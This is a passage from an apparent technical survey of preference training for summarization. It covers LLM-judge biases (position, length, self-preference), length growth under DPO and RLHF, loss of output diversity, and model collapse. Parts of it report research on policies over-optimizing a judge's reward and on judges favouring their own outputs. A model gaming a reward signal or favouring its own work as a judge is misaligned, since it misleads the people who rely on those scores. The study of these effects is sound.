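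| Feedback | Correlation with human scores | Preferred summaries written by large language models | Quality, automatic | Quality, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| 8B, one rating | 0.358 | 89.3% | 0.628 | 0.787 |
| 70B, one rating | 0.470 | 93.8% | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| 70B, three ratings | 0.589 | 94.9% | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| 70B, detailed checks | 0.649 | 80.7% | 0.735 | 0.879 |

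Detailed checks gave by far the best results. With them, the 8B model beat an untrained 70B model, which people scored at 0.801. Asking for three ratings instead of one made the feedback correlate better with human scores but did not improve the trained model.

Song and colleagues think the model learned too little from the ratings because nearly all the preferred summaries came from large language models and most of the rejected ones came from older models. Older models wrote 81% of the rejected summaries with three ratings, but only 31% with detailed checks. Many pairs from the detailed checks therefore compared two summaries by large language models, and a policy couldn't learn to tell them apart just by recognizing the older models' style.

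Training on weak feedback from the 8B model also lowered the share of sentences that people judged faithful, from 90.2% to 86.8%. Training on pairs chosen only for conciseness nearly doubled the conciseness score, from 0.450 to 0.892, but lowered completeness from 0.583 to 0.493.

As in SLiC-HF, the losing summaries were important. Fine-tuning on only the best of the 13 summaries of each document raised an average score that also included original wording only from 0.648 to 0.651, compared with 0.723 for DPO. The first 13,000 pairs produced about three-quarters of DPO's gain on the main measure.

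### Position and length

Many judges are sensitive to the order in which they read two summaries. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, PaLM 2-L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2-XS did so in 56%. In these cases the large model nearly always favored the first position and the small one the second, so no fixed correction would suit both. In the study by Liu and colleagues, where the comparisons were closer, GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers in 51% of pairs and chose the second summary 74% of the time.

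Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes the advantage of position. If a judge's choice depends only on position, each summary gets a probability of 0.5, and the pair gives the reward model no information about which is better. A judge whose choice often changes with the order therefore yields few informative labels, even after averaging.

Length is harder to correct for because a longer summary may be better. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between a summary's length and its ranking. They also found that GPT-4 preferred the shorter summary in nine of 20 pairs where GPT-3.5's summary was longer than that of a model trained on GPT-4's rankings. The length adjustment in Lee and colleagues' table, which cut the win rate from 71% to 59%, corrects the final evaluation but leaves any length bias in the training labels.

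### Recognizing and preferring one's own summaries

A judge may also favor summaries that it wrote itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on 1,000 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model compared its own summary with one by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary it preferred, and a separate prompt asked which it had written. The scores are the average probability it gave to its own summary over both orders, so 0.5 means no preference or no ability to recognize it:

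| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSum | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, XSum | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 showed a strong preference for its own summaries, and it was also the best at recognizing them. To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to identify its own summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. On other articles from that dataset, its recognition score rose to 0.959 and its preference score to 0.970. On XSum, its recognition score rose to 0.764 and its preference score to 0.787.

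As a control, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Recognition and preference stayed closely matched in these copies too. The researchers interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning itself hadn't created the link.

The control results may also arise because a fine-tuned copy applies the rule it has just learned to any prompt that asks it to choose "1" or "2". The copy trained on CNN/DailyMail to choose the longer summary had a recognition score of 0.169 and a preference score of 0.188 on that dataset. A copy trained to choose its own summary could also be applying its learned rule to both tasks, in which case the experiment would do little to explain why an ordinary model prefers its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established causation.

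A simpler test gives more direct evidence that authorship can affect a judgment. On XSum, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 when the prompt correctly named each summary's author to 0.32 when the names were swapped, but on CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Also, prompts for labeling training data don't normally name the authors.

### Bias or better writing?

GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries because they were better. Panickssery and colleagues didn't have people rate the summaries, and the judges favored their own summaries most strongly over the human references, which are often poor in these datasets. However, the researchers note that two models' preference scores against each other could add up to more than 1, which means both models favored their own summaries of some articles.

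Questions with known answers make it easier to tell whether a model prefers its own answers because of bias or because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math, factual and programming questions on which only one of two answers was correct. On math problems, when the 72B Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

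Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong when the other was right. A judge whose answer is better on 80 questions and worse on 4 might choose its own answer on all 80 and on 3 of the 4. About 96% of those choices would be correct, even though it overlooked three of its four mistakes.

For open-ended tasks such as summarization, which have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge with a panel of three other models. It measures the judge's bias as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. On general instructions, the 72B Qwen2.5 model gave itself a 52.3% win rate against a Llama model, while the panel gave it 54.5%, so it slightly underrated itself. The bias fell from 41.7 percentage points for a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 points for a 14B one.

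But this measure counts incompetence as bias. A judge that picks winners at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate, however bad they are. If those answers should win only 8% of the time, guessing alone produces a gap of 42 points, about what the smallest model showed.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer $o_J$ was worse than a third model's answer $o_R$, then replaced it with another model's answer $o_K$ that was also worse than $o_R$. Self-preference is the difference

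$$\Delta s = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that the judge chooses the first answer in the brackets. A judge that guesses scores about zero. Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

For summaries, no self-preference remained when the researchers reran the experiment of Panickssery and colleagues with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. When GPT-4's own summary of a CNN/DailyMail article was the worse one, GPT-4 chose it 49.2% of the time, but it chose other models' worse summaries 17.8 percentage points more often. The differences for GPT-3.5 and for XSum were 18 to 23 points in the same direction.

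Each result rests on only 59 to 173 cases and on GPT-5's verdicts. The other models' summaries may also have lost by smaller margins than the judge's own. GPT-5 comes from the same developer as both judges, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models from their own family even after adjusting for quality. The safest conclusion is that the original experiment doesn't establish self-preference in summaries, not that models are biased against their own summaries.

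On other tasks, some self-preference remained after the control, especially in larger models. For Qwen2.5 on general instructions, this preference rose from about zero in the 0.5B model to 11.9 points in the 32B model, the opposite of the trend in *Beyond the Surface*. A large model may therefore judge better overall and still favor its own mistakes more than a small one does.

Other studies of summaries found no uniform pattern of self-preference. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other models scored them, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analyzed over 94,000 judgments and found that judges preferred machine-written summaries to human ones more strongly when the two shared fewer phrases. The judges also preferred small models'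 summaries to human ones, so some apparent self-preference may be a general preference for machine-written text.

Hiding differences in style can reduce a judge's preference for its own outputs. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the measured bias of an 8B Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have the judge reason before it decides. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced mistaken choices in a judge's own favor, but with the control added, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects and sometimes more self-preference in Qwen models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* avoids the most direct form of self-preference by discarding each model's scores for its own summaries.

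### When one model writes, ranks and learns

A small bias in the labels could have a large effect after training. Suppose a judge's score is a summary's true quality plus a bonus $b$ for its own style, and a reward model learns these scores exactly. Under the formula for the best policy in the theory behind DPO, training multiplies the probability of a summary in that style, relative to an equally good summary in another style, by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.5$, the judge prefers its own style only 62% of the time when quality is equal, but with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the relative probability of that style by about 148.

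When the same model is both judge and policy and writes both summaries in a pair, any bonus the judge gives its own work applies to both and cancels out. The judge could still favor the summary more typical of its own writing. The risk is greater when the candidates come from different models, because the judge's preference for its own style can decide which model's summaries win.

Over several rounds, the policy could move closer to the judge's style, and the same judge would score each round as an improvement. Panickssery et al. and Lee et al. both warn that training could amplify a judge's biases in this way, but neither group measured this effect in a summarization model.

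Experiments show that a model can learn to write summaries that its judge rates more highly than people do. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries of the BART model trained on GPT-4's rankings above its own, while crowd workers preferred GPT-3.5's. This is over-optimization rather than self-preference, since GPT-3.5 rated its own summaries lower.

In Song and colleagues' experiment, an 8B Llama model trained on its own ratings produced less faithful summaries. However, other models had written the summaries it rated, and it was a less accurate judge than the 70B model, which could explain the decline without any self-preference. Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2-XS policy improved with labels from a model of the same size, though the labeler had different training. They used the same model as judge and starting policy only for dialogue, where people preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's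 66% of the time. A judge can therefore improve a copy of itself, but measuring the harm from self-preference would require a comparison with an equally accurate judge from an unrelated model family.

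## Effects on the length and variety of summaries

Preference training can change a model's summaries in ways that average quality scores don't show. SLiC-HF's summaries grew from about 24 words to 38, and in other experiments, a trained model's summaries of the same post became much more alike.

### How a slight preference for length grows

In OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, the preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on these comparisons with DPO. Its summaries were about twice as long on average as those in the dataset.

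The theory behind DPO helps explain how a gap of less than three tokens could have such a large effect. Because the best policy weights each summary by $e^{r/\beta}$, a small $\beta$ magnifies even a slight reward for length. Suppose each extra token is worth 0.01 points of reward. A summary 10 tokens longer than an equally good one would then win only 52.5% of comparisons. But if the starting policy's summary lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 tokens, the average length rises by $0.01 \times 10^2 / \beta$ tokens, which is 2 tokens when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 20 tokens when it is 0.05. In the experiments, smaller values of $\beta$ did produce longer outputs.

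Park and colleagues also examined DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but on the policy's outputs, length explained 30% to 46% of its variation. They conclude that the implicit reward, like a separate reward model, becomes unreliable on text unlike the training data. Part of this correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. It is the sum of a log ratio for every token, and those ratios are positive on average in text the policy generated, so longer outputs tend to have higher totals regardless of their content.

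A separate reward model can also exaggerate a preference for length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this in question answering and dialogue, not summarization, by tracking how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair. The model's confidence stayed low on most pairs. In most of the pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer. Length is easy to learn, so it can dominate the scores even if it only slightly influenced the labels.

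### Longer or better?

Singhal and colleagues trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three datasets. To see how much of the gain came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. They also trained models with a reward that ignored content and depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Language models judged the win rates:

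| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against fine-tuned model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

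A reward based only on length worked about as well as the learned reward. The judges' bias towards length doesn't fully explain this. On web questions, answers from the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding description.

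A longer summary can also be more informative. In the ferry example, candidate A is seven words longer than B and adds the free bus and the return date. Adding "which is a ferry service in Harwick" to B would also take seven words but would add almost no information. A statistical adjustment for length treats the two additions alike, while counting supported facts, as in the study of hospital summaries, can distinguish them. Song and colleagues found that training for conciseness alone made summaries less complete.

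### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the length of summary $y$ in tokens, and repeat DPO's derivation. With $h(y)$ again as a summary's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, the loss becomes

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log h(y_w) - \beta \log h(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

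The new term gives less weight to pairs in which the preferred summary is longer, although it may appear to do the opposite. The loss attributes part of the preference to length, which leaves less for the policy to learn from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.38 if the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer and 0.62 if it is 10 tokens shorter. In ordinary DPO, both start at 0.5.

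The penalty kept summary lengths much closer to the fine-tuned model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, it slightly lowered win rates on Reddit posts, but the change was not statistically significant. At about the same average summary length, policies with the penalty and a small $\beta$ had win rates nearly 15% higher than a policy with no penalty and a $\beta$ of 0.5. These policies had also moved further from the starting model, so longer output is not simply a side effect of a large KL divergence.

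Another approach is to balance the comparisons by length before training the reward model. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On technical questions, the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. But on web questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on dialogue its scores still had a 0.62 correlation with length.

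Newer results are also mixed. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that Park and colleagues' penalty shortened responses by only about 6% over repeated rounds of training. The developers of Ling, a Chinese large language model, report in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that plain DPO worked better than a length-regularized version, especially on math and coding.

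*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a test on Reddit summaries. Its method, which gives tokens different weights in DPO's loss function, had a win rate 8.6% higher than that of SamPO, an earlier method that samples tokens to reduce the influence of length. The evaluation counted every summary over a certain length as a loss, so some of the advantage may come from staying under the limit.

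Preference pairs can reintroduce a length bias. The experiments in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model trained to counteract length bias. Two methods that learned directly from its scores showed no trend towards longer outputs, but DPO and a related method, which learned from pairs based on the same scores, did show one. A pair records only which output scored higher, so a tiny difference in score can count as much as a large one.

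Preference training sometimes shortens outputs. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), a fine-tuned model's answers to difficult general instructions averaged 1,254 tokens. DPO reduced the average to 921 and SLiC-HF to 556.

Developers can directly reward summaries for being close to a target length. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* uses a reward of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the gap between the summary's length and the target length, divided by the target length. A summary of the right length scores 1, and one that is 50% too long or too short scores 0.61. In early trials, some summaries had been up to five times the target length.

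### Variety for one post and across posts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety in two ways, using models trained on OpenAI's Reddit data. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. If $D$ is a measure of how varied a set of texts is, $O_i$ is the set of summaries of post $i$ and $y_i$ is the first summary in that set, then

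$$\text{per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i) \qquad \text{across-input diversity} = D(\{y_1, \dots, y_N\})$$

where $N$ is 500. A model that always writes the same summary of a given post has low per-input diversity, but it can still have high across-input diversity if it writes different summaries of different posts. Low across-input diversity means that summaries of unrelated posts resemble one another.

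In the main experiments, with 7B LLaMA models, RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity of wording and meaning, and slightly reduced across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues repeated the test with OPT, another family of models. The table shows the scores for its 6.7B version:

| | Per input, fine-tuned | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, fine-tuned | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (share of distinct phrases) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
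| Meaning (average dissimilarity) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06 on the first measure, so the RLHF policy wrote almost the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts were as varied as the fine-tuned model's. But the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, lost variety across posts, and its wording score fell from 0.86 to 0.69.

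The RLHF model summarized better than the fine-tuned model. According to GPT-4, its summaries beat the reference summaries more often, both on Reddit posts and on CNN/DailyMail articles, which neither model had seen in training. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model worked better still. All three methods did worse on news than on Reddit, by similar amounts, so RLHF's advantage on news came from being better overall, not from a smaller drop on unfamiliar text.

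The evidence from people is weaker. In a check with 25 documents from each dataset, people preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 48% of the time on Reddit, compared with 40% for the fine-tuned model. On news, the rate was 30% for both models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates on the same news articles were 24% for the RLHF model and 8% for the fine-tuned model.

### Why preference training narrows output

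The exponent $1/\beta$ that magnifies a preference for length also magnifies other slight preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyzes a choice between two outputs. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the best policy under RLHF or DPO has

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

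Suppose 60% of people prefer "arrested" to "detained" and the starting policy uses the two words equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy uses "arrested" about 98% of the time, even though the labels are no evidence that readers wanted "detained" to disappear.

Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty coefficient made summaries less varied and generally worse, although the formula implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more variety. They don't explain this result. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an argument that the KL term causes the loss of diversity, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximizing average reward.

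Several newer methods change the training signal. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes one that favors varied outputs among the preferred ones and another that treats outputs of similar quality as ties instead of picking a winner. The paper's own method, for AI agents that act over many steps, aims to keep several successful courses of action probable. It is unclear how much these methods would help with summaries.

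### Less to compare in the next round

Kirk and colleagues point out that variety matters less for a summarization system than for a chatbot. A reader usually sees only one summary, but a developer who wants to rank new candidates from an RLHF policy needs them to differ. If all 16 candidates have nearly the same content, the differences in quality will be small and the ranking may mostly reflect noise.

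Kirk and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models may be better when developers plan to sample many outputs and select among them. This conflicts with the advantage of training on fresh samples from the current policy. The fine-tuned model is also not always the more varied one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some model families lose the most variety during fine-tuning and others during DPO.

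### Training on unfiltered or selected output

A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can perform worse over time, which researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reviews evidence that the output drifts away from real data and becomes less varied, and that mixing in real data makes training more stable.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, compared unfiltered and selected output in one round of news summarization. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one-eighth of the XL-Sum dataset, then had it write one summary for each of the dataset's 307,000 training articles. New copies of Llama 2 trained on different selections of these summaries:

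- With random selection, the new model had a lower ROUGE-1 score than the original when both trained on the same number of summaries. More data nearly closed the gap.
- With the summaries closest to the references by ROUGE, the new model always beat the original. One-eighth of the generated summaries worked better than the full set of human-written references.
- With the summaries that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model found most probable, the result was about the same as with random selection, although Llama 3 itself scored higher than the original model.
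- With the summaries that the original model itself found most probable, the new model beat the original.

The second result probably overstates the benefit, because the selection and the test both used ROUGE against references. The selection also required a reference for every article.

Feng and colleagues attribute the last result to new information in the selected articles, not to the model's ability to improve by judging itself. The model chose articles that were easy to summarize from a much larger pool than it had trained on, rather than choosing among several summaries of one article. When they had a small model choose among its own answers to the same math problem, its choices didn't help. At least one of its 50 candidates was correct 60.4% of the time, but its most probable one was correct only 19.2% of the time.

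Their theory shows why an imperfect judge can be enough. Suppose that a share $p$ of the generated outputs is wrong, and that the judge keeps correct outputs with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. In a simplified yes-or-no task with unlimited data, training succeeds if

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

This is the condition for correct outputs to outnumber wrong ones among those the judge keeps. Without selection, the limit is 50%. A judge that keeps 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. But if the judge can't detect a kind of error, $\psi$ equals $\phi$ for that kind and selection doesn't help.

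### Repeated rounds with the same judge

Selecting outputs with an outside judge adds information, but repeating the process also compounds the judge's preferences. Suppose each round starts from the latest policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, and reaches the best policy for the same reward. After $t$ rounds,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so ten rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ have the same effect as one with $\beta = 0.05$. In the earlier length example, each round adds only 2 tokens, but ten rounds add 20.

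Repeatedly training a model on images selected for a fixed set of preferences can make its output less varied. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model trained this way produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred of the ten types of image in its dataset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that people's preferences may shift as they see more of a model's output, which can also reduce diversity. In both papers, real data helps keep the output from drifting.

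Language models can also get worse after early gains. *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a reward model to filter generated data over several rounds. When the amount of data stayed the same each round, performance rose and then fell. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier improvement, though very long training still caused some decline. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) found that repeated preference training raised benchmark scores on problem-solving tasks but reduced output diversity and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

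There is less evidence on summaries. The closest example is the three-round experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which copying increased. Their method had no outside judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether fresh human rankings in each round would have prevented the increase.
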